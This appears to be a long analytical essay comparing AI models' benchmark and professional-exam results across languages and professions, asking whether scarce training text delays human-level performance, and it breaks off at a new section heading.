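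Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for its Claude models, gives scores for later models, each as a percentage of that model's score in English. For older models, Anthropic used MMLU questions professionally translated into 14 languages. The current version of the page uses Global-MMLU, which covers 42 languages.

| Model | Test | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
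| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Human-translated MMLU | 94.6 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 46.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | Human-translated MMLU | 96.9 | 89.3 | 83.9 | 64.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Human-translated MMLU | 97.6 | 94.2 | 89.2 | 76.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Human-translated MMLU | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Human-translated MMLU | 96.4 | 92.4 | 78.3 | 52.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Human-translated MMLU | 98.2 | 96.7 | 91.1 | 79.7 |
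| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 98.1 | 96.6 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 99.0 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Global-MMLU | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

The Yoruba scores of 80.3% and 98.5% come from tests that use different translations and perhaps different questions, so the rise doesn't measure progress. It is safer to compare scores within one test. On the older test, the Sonnet models went from 64.9% to 79.7% in Yoruba. Part of that gain may come from extended reasoning, which the later models used and Sonnet 3.5 did not.

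In each generation, the gap is widest for Haiku, Anthropic's small model. This is consistent with small models having less capacity for many languages, although Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes.

When English scores are near the maximum, a ratio to English can also make two languages look closer than they are. Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark*, an independent ranking that uses a shorter version of Global-MMLU, lists top scores of 95 in English and 94 in Hindi. If Claude Fable 5.2 also scored 95% in English, its Yoruba score would be 93.6%. It would then get 5% of questions wrong in English and 6.4% in Yoruba, which is nearly 30% more errors in Yoruba.

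Even so, these gaps are tiny compared with the differences in the amount of text. MADLAD-400 has about 3,600 times as much English as Swahili, yet Claude Fable 5.2's Swahili score is 99.2% of its English score. Chen and Jumelet's regressions for subject-verb agreement predict that a language with 3,600 times less text would score about 20 percentage points lower. Burkert and colleagues also found that translation quality closely follows a language's web share.

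### Answering in a language and writing it

The two sets of results are consistent because they measure different abilities. To answer a multiple-choice question in Yoruba, a model has to understand the question, find the answer and choose a letter. It can use facts learned from English text and doesn't have to write any Yoruba.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compared three open models, each with and without extended reasoning. The models' ranking on a translated mathematics competition nearly matched their ranking on an English one, with a correlation of 0.94. Their ranking on multilingual questions about regional knowledge correlated at 0.83 with their scores on an English knowledge test. The models also did almost all their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question.

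Skorobogat and colleagues then sorted one model's errors in 11 languages by cause. In French, Russian and Thai, every error on the mathematics test came from faulty reasoning rather than misreading the question. In Bengali and Chinese, over 96% of errors on the regional questions came from missing or wrong facts.

The results were very different when models had to write. Like Burkert and colleagues, the researchers had models translate text out of English and back, sometimes through several languages. Leading open models scored above 88 when translating through large languages and below 50 through small ones, where 80 or more generally counts as faithful. These scores also matched users' ratings of the models much better than the exam scores did, although that comparison covered only seven large languages.

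*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a likely mechanism. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can convert a middle layer's output into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. Bafna and colleagues did this while two 8-billion-parameter models translated single words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. The middle layers often had the right meaning in the wrong language, most commonly English. For example, a model might reach "cat" and then fail to produce the Marathi word for it.

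They attributed a failure to this last step if an earlier layer had found the right meaning in any other language. By that measure, the last step caused most failures in 65% of language pairs for one model and 78% for the other. The true figures may be lower, because a correct word in any of dozens of languages counted as finding the meaning. When the word to be translated was in a small language, the models more often failed to find its meaning in the first place.

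Translation into and out of English shows the same difference on full sentences. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested models in 275 languages and scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many letter sequences and words it shared with a human translation.

| Translated text available in the language | GPT-OSS 120B, into English | GPT-OSS 120B, out of English | Gemma 3, into English | Gemma 3, out of English |
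|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 64.6 | 63.6 | 65.3 | 62.6 |
| Middle | 49.9 | 43.7 | 51.3 | 40.9 |
| Low | 33.6 | 26.0 | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| Very low | 25.4 | 16.0 | 27.4 | 14.8 |
| None | 24.3 | 13.4 | 24.6 | 11.6 |

Both models translate into and out of English about equally well for languages with a lot of training text. As the amount of text falls, translation out of English gets worse faster. The size of the difference is uncertain because the measure isn't designed to compare different output languages. Scores for translation into English also fall a long way, so understanding a language depends on the amount of text in it too, though less strongly than writing it does.

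Training on more text in small languages improved a model's writing in those languages more than its understanding of them. For the "low" group, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 27.5 when translating into English and 13.1 when translating out of it. Alastruey and colleagues trained a model based on Llama 3 further on text in more than a thousand languages, and it scored 38.7 and 30.8. The gain was 11 points for understanding and 18 for writing, although some of it may come from practice at translation. When the team had models translate the Bible into 1,560 languages, the general-purpose models' output was close to random in all but their best 300 to 400, while the specialised models could handle about 1,200.

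Models still tend to understand text less well in other languages than in English, a gap that multiple-choice exams can miss. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models the same evidence in English and in 16 other languages and scored their answers from 0 to 1. Scores averaged 0.077 lower in the other languages, and the gap generally widened for languages with fewer digital resources. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score, 0.489, but also the largest gap, 0.101, or about a fifth of its English score.

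Plenty of text in a related language can't fully make up for a shortage in the language itself either. Luxembourgish is close to German and has many multilingual speakers, so it should benefit from transfer more than most small languages. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) still concludes that it needs data of its own.

When models reach human level in a language therefore depends heavily on the task. A model may answer exam questions nearly as well in Yoruba as in English years before it writes Yoruba as well as a native speaker. Burkert and colleagues found that the translation gap for small languages is also narrowing with successive releases, so the gap in writing may narrow too, but more slowly. Similarly, models could pass professional exams that draw on general science and reasoning well before they can write a competent report in a small trade's own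 terms.

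## The order in which models passed professional examinations

Professional examinations are a good way to check whether models reach human level sooner in fields with more training text, because each has a pass mark and researchers have tested successive models on similar questions. The table shows when models first reached the pass mark on the American medical licensing examination, the bar examination, the Certified Public Accountant (CPA) examination, and each of the three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) examination, which investment professionals take.

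| Examination | Format | Pass mark | Earlier model that failed | First model to pass | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licence | Multiple choice | 60% | A model from September 2021, 38.1% | GPT-3.5, 60.2%, or Med-PaLM, 67.2% | 2022 |
| Bar | Multiple choice, essays and practical writing tasks | 260 to 272 out of 400, depending on the state | GPT-3.5, 213 | GPT-4, 297 | March 2023 |
| CPA, four papers | Multiple choice and simulated tasks, many with calculations | 75 on a scale from 0 to 99 | GPT-3.5, 35 to 48% | GPT-4, 78 to 91.5% | March 2023 |
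| CFA Level I | Separate multiple-choice questions | About 70% | GPT-3.5, 63.0% | GPT-4, 74.6% | March 2023 |
| CFA Level II | Multiple choice about case descriptions | About 60% | GPT-3.5, 47.6% | GPT-4, 61.4% | March 2023 |
| CFA Level III | Multiple choice about cases, and written answers | About 63% | GPT-4, 62.0% | GPT-4o, 67.8%, or DeepSeek-R1, 67.4% | August 2024 or January 2025 |

These dates are approximate. Most of the scores come from practice questions, and the CFA Institute doesn't publish its pass marks, so researchers estimate them using information from candidates and preparation companies. Some test questions may also have leaked into the training text, which would inflate any of these scores.

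### Medicine came first, narrowly

Researchers mostly test medical knowledge with MedQA, a collection of licensing exam questions. According to *AgentClinic* (2024), accuracy on it rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023. In December 2022, Google announced Med-PaLM, a model it had adapted to medicine. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes Med-PaLM as the first model to exceed the pass mark.

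GPT-3.5, a general model, may have passed before Med-PaLM. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) got 60.2% from it by including solved examples in the prompt and combining several of its answers. They posted the paper in July 2022 but added results later, so this score may have come after Med-PaLM's. Either way, the first model to pass came out in 2022.

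If GPT-3.5 is included, the same family of models passed in medicine and failed in law. But the comparison favours medicine, because the medical questions were all multiple choice and the researchers pooled several answers to each. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, GPT-3.5 scored 50.3% on the multiple-choice half of a bar examination, where guessing would score 25%.

The expert standard for MedQA is 87%. Med-PaLM 2 fell just short in May 2023, with 86.5%, and GPT-4 scored 90.2% that November with elaborate prompting. If results are dated by the model's release, GPT-4 reached expert level in medicine on the same day that it passed the bar.

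By 2026, a model no longer had to be large to pass on these questions. All twelve models in *From Small to Large* (2026) passed, including one with 4 billion parameters, and the best beat the expert score by 7.7 points. On MedBullets, another set of medical questions, every model scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower. On a third set, MedMCQA, the best model was below the expert score of 90%. Whether models have reached expert level in medicine therefore depends on which questions are used, even among multiple-choice sets.

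### The dispute over the bar result

Tech Brew (2024) reports that GPT-4's score of 297 was high enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the Uniform Bar Exam. Pass marks range from 260 to 272, according to Fast Company Middle East. The dispute is mainly about how GPT-4 compares with human candidates.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced OpenAI's 90th-percentile figure for GPT-4 to results from a February sitting in Illinois. Many February candidates have already failed in July, and they score well below the average candidate. Martínez puts the same score at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and about the 48th among those who passed. The latter figure is slightly above the 45th percentile that *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* quotes from a 2023 draft.

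GPT-4 did much worse on the written parts, where Martínez estimates it scored at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. Martínez reproduced its multiple-choice score but questioned how the original team marked the written answers. The original researchers reject the re-analysis, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. *Caveat Lector* (2024) adds that GPT-4 had passed the whole examination only once and that nobody had repeated the experiment.

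The date when models reached the bar exam's pass mark is fairly certain. GPT-4 scored 25 points more than the strictest state requires, so it would have failed there only if its written answers were overmarked by more than that. The date when models matched a typical lawyer is much less certain, especially for legal writing.

### GPT-4's strong and weak examinations

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gives results for dozens of other examinations, most of which GPT-3.5 also took. The table shows a selection. The Advanced Placement (AP) examinations are for American secondary school students, and the GRE is for applicants to graduate school.

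| Examination | GPT-3.5, percentile | GPT-4, percentile |
|---|---|---|
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 31st to 33rd | 99th to 100th |
| GRE, verbal | 63rd | 99th |
| Bar, by OpenAI's estimate | About 10th | About 90th |
| AP Calculus BC | 0 to 7th | 43rd to 59th |
| GRE, writing | 54th | 54th |
| AP English Literature | 8th to 22nd | 8th to 22nd |
| Codeforces programming contests | Below 5th | Below 5th |

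The kind of answer an examination requires predicts this spread in results better than the amount of text on each subject does. GPT-4 gained most where it could choose an answer or state one briefly, and gained nothing on the GRE essays, the literature examination or the programming contests, which require a sustained argument or a working program.

Examinations in the same subject can vary widely in difficulty. On the written theory tests for three increasingly advanced sommelier certificates, GPT-3.5 scored 80%, 58% and 46%, and GPT-4 scored 92%, 86% and 77%. The higher levels probably ask about rarer facts, so the lower scores are consistent with an effect of exposure, but wine's overall share of the training text is the same for all three levels and so can't explain the differences between them.

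Single results can also be misleading. GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on a mathematics contest for younger students, below GPT-3.5's 36, but 60 on the harder contest for older students. If models take each examination only once, a different set of questions could easily change the order in which they pass them.

### Accountancy with and without calculation

The CPA examination has four sections, on auditing, business, financial reporting, and regulation. In January 2023, Bommarito, Bommarito and colleagues, in *GPT as Knowledge Worker*, gave GPT-3.5 an official sample of the regulation section, which is mostly about tax and business law. Of its 40 questions, 15 were multiple choice and 24 asked for an exact amount of money. GPT-3.5 got 14.4% right. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and left the rest blank would get 6 to 9%.

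The same team then ran a test that required no calculation. The lead author, a qualified accountant, wrote 208 multiple-choice questions on knowledge and its application, covering all four exam papers. GPT-3.5 scored 57.6%, and the right answer was among its top two choices 82.1% of the time. An earlier version of GPT-3 had scored about 30%.

GPT-3.5 had evidently learned much about accountancy from its training text, and the need to calculate seems to have held it back more than a shortage of text. The comparison is imperfect because the sample paper also made guessing harder.

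The most commonly quoted scores on the full set of papers are 35 to 48% for GPT-3.5 and 78 to 91.5% for GPT-4. These scores are less well documented than the others in the table of crossing dates. The official pass mark of 75 is a scaled score, not a percentage of questions answered correctly. GPT-4 was probably the first to pass, because the gap between the two models is wide, but this is the least certain of the March 2023 dates.

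### Three levels of one qualification

The three CFA examinations come closest to testing the same body of text in different formats. Levels I and II cover the same ten topics, and Level III applies much of this material to managing portfolios. If the amount of text about finance determined when models passed, they should have passed all three levels at about the same time.

*Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested old and new models on the same 980 practice questions. The table shows their percentage scores when they reasoned step by step. The Level III score averages the multiple-choice and written halves.

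| Model | Version tested | Level I (pass mark 70) | Level II (pass mark 60) | Level III (pass mark 63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | January 2024 | 64.4 | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 80.9 | 69.9 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 90.6 | 73.9 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 96.7 | 92.6 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 86.2 |

Whether GPT-4 passed Level II of the CFA exam depended on the prompt, even with the same model and training text, so it is only partly right to say that it failed. In the original experiment, Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues (*Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?*, 2023) found that it scored 57.4% when it answered immediately, below the estimated pass mark. It scored just above that mark when it reasoned first (61.4%) and when the prompt contained four solved examples (60.5%).

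Level II questions were harder for models partly because their prompts were about nine times as long as those for Level I, had about nine times as many tables, and required the model to work out which details of the case mattered.

It is less clear when models first passed Level III. GPT-4o passed in Patel and colleagues' test but scored only 55.0% in an earlier test, reported in *The State of the Art of Large Language Models* (Mahfouz, Callanan and colleagues, 2024). The two teams used different practice papers and perhaps different versions of GPT-4o. Patel and colleagues relied on a language model to mark the written answers, while Mahfouz and colleagues had a qualified analyst check the model's marks.

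*Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of a pass. It tested 23 models. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scored 67.4%, and o4-mini, a later reasoning model, scored 79.1%. A certified human marker gave the written answers 5.6 points more on average than the language-model marker did, so lenient automatic marking can't account for these passes.

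Written answers caused most of the delay at Level III. In Mahfouz and colleagues' test, Claude 3 Opus had the best multiple-choice score, at 65.8%, but got 6.8% of the marks for written answers. In Shetty and colleagues' test, reasoning models beat the others by 12 points on written answers but by less than 4 on multiple choice.

### Supplying the missing text

Mahfouz and colleagues also tested more directly whether models lacked the relevant text. For each multiple-choice question, they gave Llama 3 the textbook passage the publisher had matched to it. The 70-billion-parameter version gained 9 points on Level I, 3 on Level II and 1 on Level III. The 8-billion-parameter version gained 12 points on Level I but lost 5 on Level II and 11 on Level III.

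At the higher levels, the models seem to have had trouble applying general principles to a particular case. If a shortage of text had been the main barrier, the passages should have helped at those levels too. But a single passage may not contain everything a question requires, and Level III had so few questions that gains of 1 to 3 points could be chance. The test also left out the written answers.

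Palmyra-Fin, which its developer trained specially for finance, scored 63.4% on Level III in Shetty and colleagues' test, below DeepSeek-R1 and other general reasoning models. It may have started from a weaker base model, so the extra training may still have improved its score.

Gaps in knowledge still caused some errors. Callanan and colleagues examined the Level I questions that GPT-4 got right when it answered immediately and wrong when it reasoned first. Half of these errors came from missing or mistaken knowledge and 29% from calculation. For Level II, knowledge errors made up 80%. These percentages cover a small and unusual group of questions rather than all of GPT-4's errors, but they are a reason not to attribute everything to format.

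Newer models can recall most of the relevant facts but still misapply them. In Patel and colleagues' test, GPT-5 made no errors in quantitative methods at Level II but missed 4 of the 24 ethics questions. One of the missed questions described an analyst and a supervisor who built an investment model in their own time, offered it to their employer, and sold it elsewhere after the employer declined. GPT-5 identified the relevant rules on loyalty and outside payments but wrongly concluded that both had broken them.

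### How much text does each profession have?

Nobody has measured how much text about each of these professions was in the training data of a model that passed. The nearest substitutes are counts of text on broad subjects in open web collections. *LP Data Pipeline* (2024) sorted the English pages of one Common Crawl release into medical, financial, legal and other text. The table compares its counts with Wettig and colleagues' shares of web text before and after the educational filter.

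| Measure | Medicine or health | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of web text (Wettig and colleagues) | 6.5% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| Share after the educational filter (Wettig and colleagues) | 14.3% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Tokens in one release (*LP Data Pipeline*) | 4.27 billion | 3.99 billion | 2.02 billion |

These categories are much broader than the professions. Wettig and colleagues' health category includes wellness and veterinary science, and their finance category includes marketing and credit cards. Neither source counts accountancy separately.

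Medicine has about twice as much text as law by both unfiltered measures. If training data grows by a factor of 3.7 a year, the formula for crossing dates predicts that models will pass the law exam about seven months after the medical one. The actual delay was between three months and a year, which is consistent with that prediction. With the filtered shares, however, the predicted delay is 17 months, which is too long. It is hard to confirm the prediction with a single pair of professions when it depends this much on the choice of filter.

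Finance fits this pattern less well. It has about as much unfiltered text as medicine and more than law, so models should have passed its examinations before the bar. Instead, GPT-4 passed the bar and the first two CFA levels together, and models passed Level III 17 to 22 months later. A model between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 might have passed the first two levels shortly before the bar, but that wouldn't explain the long delay at Level III. The format of Level III and the reasoning it requires explain the delay better.

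A fairer test would compare subjects that share a format. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) reports results across a wide range of medical specialties. GPT-3.5 passed none of the examinations, and a January 2024 version of GPT-4 passed 222. Release dates can't put those 222 passes in order, because they all belong to the same model, so the 75 failures are more informative. If the failures were concentrated in specialties with little training text, and those examinations were no harder for human candidates, that would be good evidence that data share has an effect, because the language and style of question hardly vary between the examinations.

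## Professions with little public text

Medicine, law and finance, where models have passed the main professional examinations, all have a large public literature. In other professions, much of the working knowledge is in private manuals, the rules of a single country, or the heads of experienced people. If the amount of training text matters, models should reach human level in these professions later. A low score may mean that the relevant text was missing from training or that the work is hard. Giving the model that text, as Mahfouz and colleagues did for the CFA examinations, helps to separate the two explanations, because a model that lacked a fact should improve much more than one that can't apply it.

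### The American reactor operator examination

Until 2021, people who wanted to operate a nuclear power reactor in the United States took the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s Generic Fundamentals Examination. Each exam had 50 multiple-choice questions on plant components, reactor theory and thermodynamics, and the pass mark was 80%. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) gave 14 of these exams, with 697 usable questions in total, to Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google.

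The researchers also fine-tuned the model and let it search public handbooks on reactor engineering. They tried two ways of dividing the handbooks into passages, and the table shows the better result in each case.

| Version of the model | Correct answers | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from memory | 51.9% | 0 of 14 |
| Original, with handbooks | 64.6% | 0 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned, from memory | 75.6% | 4 of 14 |
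| Fine-tuned, with handbooks | 79.8% | 8 of 14 |

The best version was close to the pass mark but not reliably above it (95% confidence interval 76.6 to 82.6%).

Hwang and colleagues argue that scarce text helps explain the original model's low score. They write that medicine and law are among the professions the web covers best, whereas knowledge of reactor operations is mostly in regulatory filings, manufacturers' manuals and power companies' procedures. Many of these documents are private, and search engines index the rest poorly.

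This argument fits the profession better than the exam. The NRC publishes its banks of 4,289 questions and took 40 of the 50 questions on each exam directly from them. The handbooks it recommends to candidates are also public. Private material, such as a particular plant's emergency procedures, appears only in a separate written exam and an operating test. The study therefore measures how well a model knows the public part of a largely private field.

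Giving the original model the handbooks raised its score by 12.6 points, or 45% of the distance to the pass mark, so the handbooks evidently contained some of what it lacked. Fine-tuning helped more, but its effect is harder to interpret because the explanations in the training set teach facts and also show how to reason from them. The set had 3,577 questions from the NRC's banks, none worded the same as a test question. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the explanations after being given the correct answers and handbook passages. After fine-tuning, the handbooks added at most 4.2 points, probably because the model had already learned much of their content.

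The original model's scores fit poorly with a general lack of knowledge about reactors. It answered 71% of the questions with diagrams correctly, but only 47% of those without. Fine-tuning raised its score on text-only questions to 78% and lowered its score on questions with diagrams to 65%. The two sets cover different topics, so the comparison is rough, but the original model may have done poorly on text-only questions partly because of how it worked through them.

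Hwang and colleagues tested no other model, partly because power companies often can't send plant documents to an outside provider. Gemini 3 Flash wrote explanations but was not tested on the examination. The study therefore doesn't show whether or when the leading models reached human level. Models that score above 85% on graduate-level science questions may well be able to pass this examination already.

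### Separating hard papers from gaps in training

Hwang and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a model does badly on an exam paper because the questions are hard or because its training left out the topics. They measure how far the model's score on that paper falls below its own average, before and after fine-tuning. If the questions are hard, the gap should stay about the same. If the fine-tuning data omits the paper's topics, the model should improve less on that paper than on the others, and the gap should grow.

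On the 2020 exam paper for pressurised water reactors, the original model scored 4.2 points below its average and the best fine-tuned version scored 6.2 points below its own, which suggests that the questions were hard. On the 2015 paper for boiling water reactors, the original model was 3.7 points below its average and the fine-tuned version was 11.3 points below, which suggests that the fine-tuning data lacked some of the relevant material.

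The evidence for that gap is weak because scores on a 50-question exam paper vary a lot by chance. Even if all 14 papers were equally hard, at least one would fall 11 points below average about 40% of the time. The method also can't detect gaps in pretraining, because the original model was already pretrained.

Testing the effect of pretraining text would require a model whose training text is public, such as Olmo 3. The NRC labels each question in its banks with the competence it tests, so researchers could count the training documents on each topic. They could then check, as with the Polish medical specialties, whether the model did worst on topics that had few documents but were no harder for human candidates.

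### Korean law and universal science

Some professional knowledge is public but exists mainly in one country's language. *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces KMMLU-Pro, a set of 2,822 multiple-choice questions from the latest examinations for 14 Korean professional licences. Most of these examinations require an average of 60% and at least 40% in every subject to pass. Some licences also require written papers, which KMMLU-Pro leaves out.

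Many models passed the medical examinations, but most failed those in law, tax and accounting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did best, passing 12 of the 14 examinations, so it must have passed at least two of the four in law. Hong and colleagues report that no model passed the examinations for public accountants or for judicial scriveners, who prepare court and registration documents. The scriveners' examination has no required average, so the models failed it by scoring below 40% in at least one subject.

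The pharmacists' examination gives a cleaner comparison because it tests science and Korean law in the same format. Three models, including o3-mini, scored over 85% overall but failed because they scored too low in the subject that covers law. The Korean language can't have been the main obstacle, since they answered the science questions in Korean too.

Hong and colleagues also compared four models' scores on KMMLU-Pro with their scores on MMLU questions translated into Korean. The two scores were close in medicine, but in law the models did much worse on the Korean licensing exams than on the translated questions, which are based on American law. The models could evidently answer legal questions in Korean when the law was American. The Korean law exams may also be harder than MMLU's law questions, but the close match in medicine makes it less likely that the licensing exams are generally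 harder.

Together, these comparisons are good evidence that knowledge of local law lagged behind knowledge of science in the models of early 2025. The division between law and science is imperfect, because two of the five medical licences are in traditional Korean medicine.

No model passed the accountancy or judicial scriveners' examinations. Extra reasoning improved many models' scores in accountancy, which involves a lot of calculation, but made little difference for judicial scriveners. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers few facts that a model has not encoded, so models seem to fail the scriveners' examination because they lacked relevant training text, and the accountants' more because it is difficult. Researchers could check this by giving models the relevant Korean statutes with each question. If the explanation is right, scores should rise much more on the scriveners'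 examination than on the accountants'.

### Farming, computing and architecture

The same team's other collection, KMMLU-Redux, has 2,587 questions from 100 Korean technical qualifications. Hong and colleagues report that leading reasoning models scored below 80% in safety management, mining and architecture, and they describe such fields as underrepresented or highly specialised. The mining result means little on its own because, judging by the scores, the field has only 19 questions. Computing and farming have about 185 questions each, and computing probably has far more text on the web.

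| Model | Information and communication | Agriculture, forestry and fisheries | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 72.4% | 65.4% | 52.1% |
| The same model with reasoning | 76.2% | 64.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 73.0% | 62.7% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.6% | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| o1 | 80.5% | 84.9% | 70.4% |

Without reasoning, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3 did 7 to 10 points worse in farming than in computing, as expected if models do worse in fields with less training text. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base model as V3, scored 20 points higher than V3 in farming and closed the gap with computing. V3 had probably learned much of the necessary material in pretraining but failed to use it, although R1's later training may have added some. Reasoning did not improve Qwen3's farming score, so Qwen3 may have lacked the facts.

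Of the 14 fields, o1 did worst in architecture, though it is not an obscure subject. This might be because of Korean building rules, or because the questions were harder than in other fields. The fields are also difficult to compare because the team removed any question that at least four of seven small models answered correctly, which may have removed more of the easy questions in well-documented fields.

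### Patent rules that models know but misapply

European patent law is specialised, but its main texts are public. *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (Khera, Alamian and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 480 true-or-false statements from the legal part of the preliminary examination for European patent attorneys, taken from the 2012 to 2024 papers. Guessing would score about 50%. OpenAI's o1 scored 82%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75% and GPT-4o 70%. All were below the 90% that the researchers consider a professional standard.

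Patent professionals also marked a sample of the models' explanations without knowing which model had written them. Many models could define novelty and inventive step but confused them when applying them to a case. An invention is novel if no single earlier document discloses all its features together. It involves an inventive step if a specialist would not have found it obvious, even after combining several documents. An invention can therefore be novel but obvious. Some models explained this difference correctly but then called such an invention "not novel" in the same answer.

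Models also made mistakes with deadlines. Claude 3 Opus correctly allowed for weekends in one question but overlooked the Easter holidays in another, even though that question mentioned Easter.

More text about patent law would not necessarily prevent these errors. Khera and colleagues could not tell whether DeepSeek V3's mistakes came from gaps in its training text or from faulty logic. DeepSeek-R1 has the same base model as V3 and correctly explained several cases that V3 got wrong, including some about divisional applications, which split one patent application into several. V3's pretraining text therefore probably included the rules. However, R1's overall accuracy was only slightly higher, at 66% compared with 61%.

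Jiang and colleagues' work on specific facts suggested that a profession might be hard for models to learn if it gives common words special meanings. Khera and colleagues measured the similarity between Gemma 2's numerical representations of individual words, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. "Novel" and "inventive" scored 0.73, while "inventive" and "nonobvious" scored 0.69, although only the second pair are synonyms in patent law. This is weak evidence, because a model adjusts its representation of a word to the surrounding text, and even words with opposite meanings can start out similar.

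Supplying the relevant articles of the European Patent Convention with each question would help to separate errors in applying the law from errors in knowing or recalling it, because only the first kind would remain. The tested models date from 2023 to early 2025, so today's models may make far fewer errors of either kind.

### The Japanese dietitian examination

In *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids*, Nagamori, Kosai and colleagues (2025) give scarce text as one explanation for chatbots' weak results on Japan's 2023 examination for registered dietitians. They asked 188 of its questions in ten separate trials. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, scored 42.8%, below the 60% pass mark. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used GPT-4, scored 66.2% in its "precise" mode, 61.4% in "creative" and 43.3% in "balanced".

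Other researchers had reported higher scores on Japanese medical and pharmacy examinations. Nagamori and colleagues suggest that models train on much less text about dietetics than about general medicine. They point out that all the systems did relatively badly in nutrition education, a specialised subject, and better in human biology and basic nutrition.

Two of the study's results count against missing training text as the explanation for the low scores. When ChatGPT was given the questions with the correct answers and short explanations beforehand, its score rose only to 53.5%. A model that still fails with the answers in its prompt has some problem besides missing text. Scores also differed by up to 23 points between Bing's modes. If the modes all ran the same version of GPT-4, they had the same training text, so the difference must have come from their settings or from how they used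 web search.

Human marks in each subject would show whether candidates also find nutrition education hard. If they do, a lack of text is a less likely cause of the models' low scores. The models tested are now several generations old.

### Executive decisions and unwritten standards

Experienced managers rarely write down how they make difficult decisions, and the documents they do write often stay inside the company. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) contains 413 tasks that 47 professionals wrote based on cases they had worked on in Europe. For each task, the professionals also wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 points that a good answer should cover. Two experts marked each answer against the checklist and rated five qualities, such as reasoning, from 1 to 5. A task counted as solved if the answer met at least 60% of the checklist and had an average rating of at least 3.

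Claude Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, and none of the other four models solved more than 35%. For 33 of the tasks, the people who set them also wrote answers, which other experts marked without knowing who wrote them. These people solved 92.4% of the 33 tasks, and Claude Fable 5 solved 39.4%.

The people who wrote the human answers met 94.9% of the checklist points, compared with 54.8% for Claude Fable 5. That gap probably exaggerates the human advantage, because the same people had also written the checklists. Average quality ratings were much closer, at 4.33 for the human answers and 4.04 for the model's. Still, markers preferred the human answer to every model's answer in 74% of rankings, so knowing the checklist is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

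The task selection also worked against models. The professionals had to rewrite each task or its checklist until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the points, which took about 30 attempts on average. This favours points that models are likely to miss. In one task, the head of a German grocery chain wants a one-page memo on whether to expand into Italy. The checklist includes the political risk of job cuts, which the task never mentions, and a breakdown of spending over five years. One model recommended investing mainly in Germany and running a small Italian trial. The two markers gave it 2 and 1.5 points out of 8.

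These low scores are probably not due mainly to a lack of facts about European markets. The tasks were designed to contain the information needed, and the models were rated lowest on reasoning. They did better on local rules and customs, where a lack of training text should have hurt them most.

A lack of public examples of good judgement could still hold models back. If few board memos become public, models have little chance to learn which omissions an experienced executive would consider serious. Researchers could test this by showing a model several tasks from the same professionals, with their checklists and their own answers, before giving it a new task. A large improvement would mean that the model had mostly lacked knowledge of what these experts expect, while a small one would suggest that the judgement itself is more likely the difficulty.

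The human standard also needs a better test, in which experts who have never seen the checklist answer the same tasks. If their scores were close to the models', much of the gap would come from the checklists. The markers often disagreed about the same answer. Their checklist scores had a correlation of 0.52, and their quality ratings had a correlation of 0.29. Human level is therefore much harder to establish for these decisions than for an examination with an answer key.

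## Whether scarce documentation delays AI skill in hazardous fields

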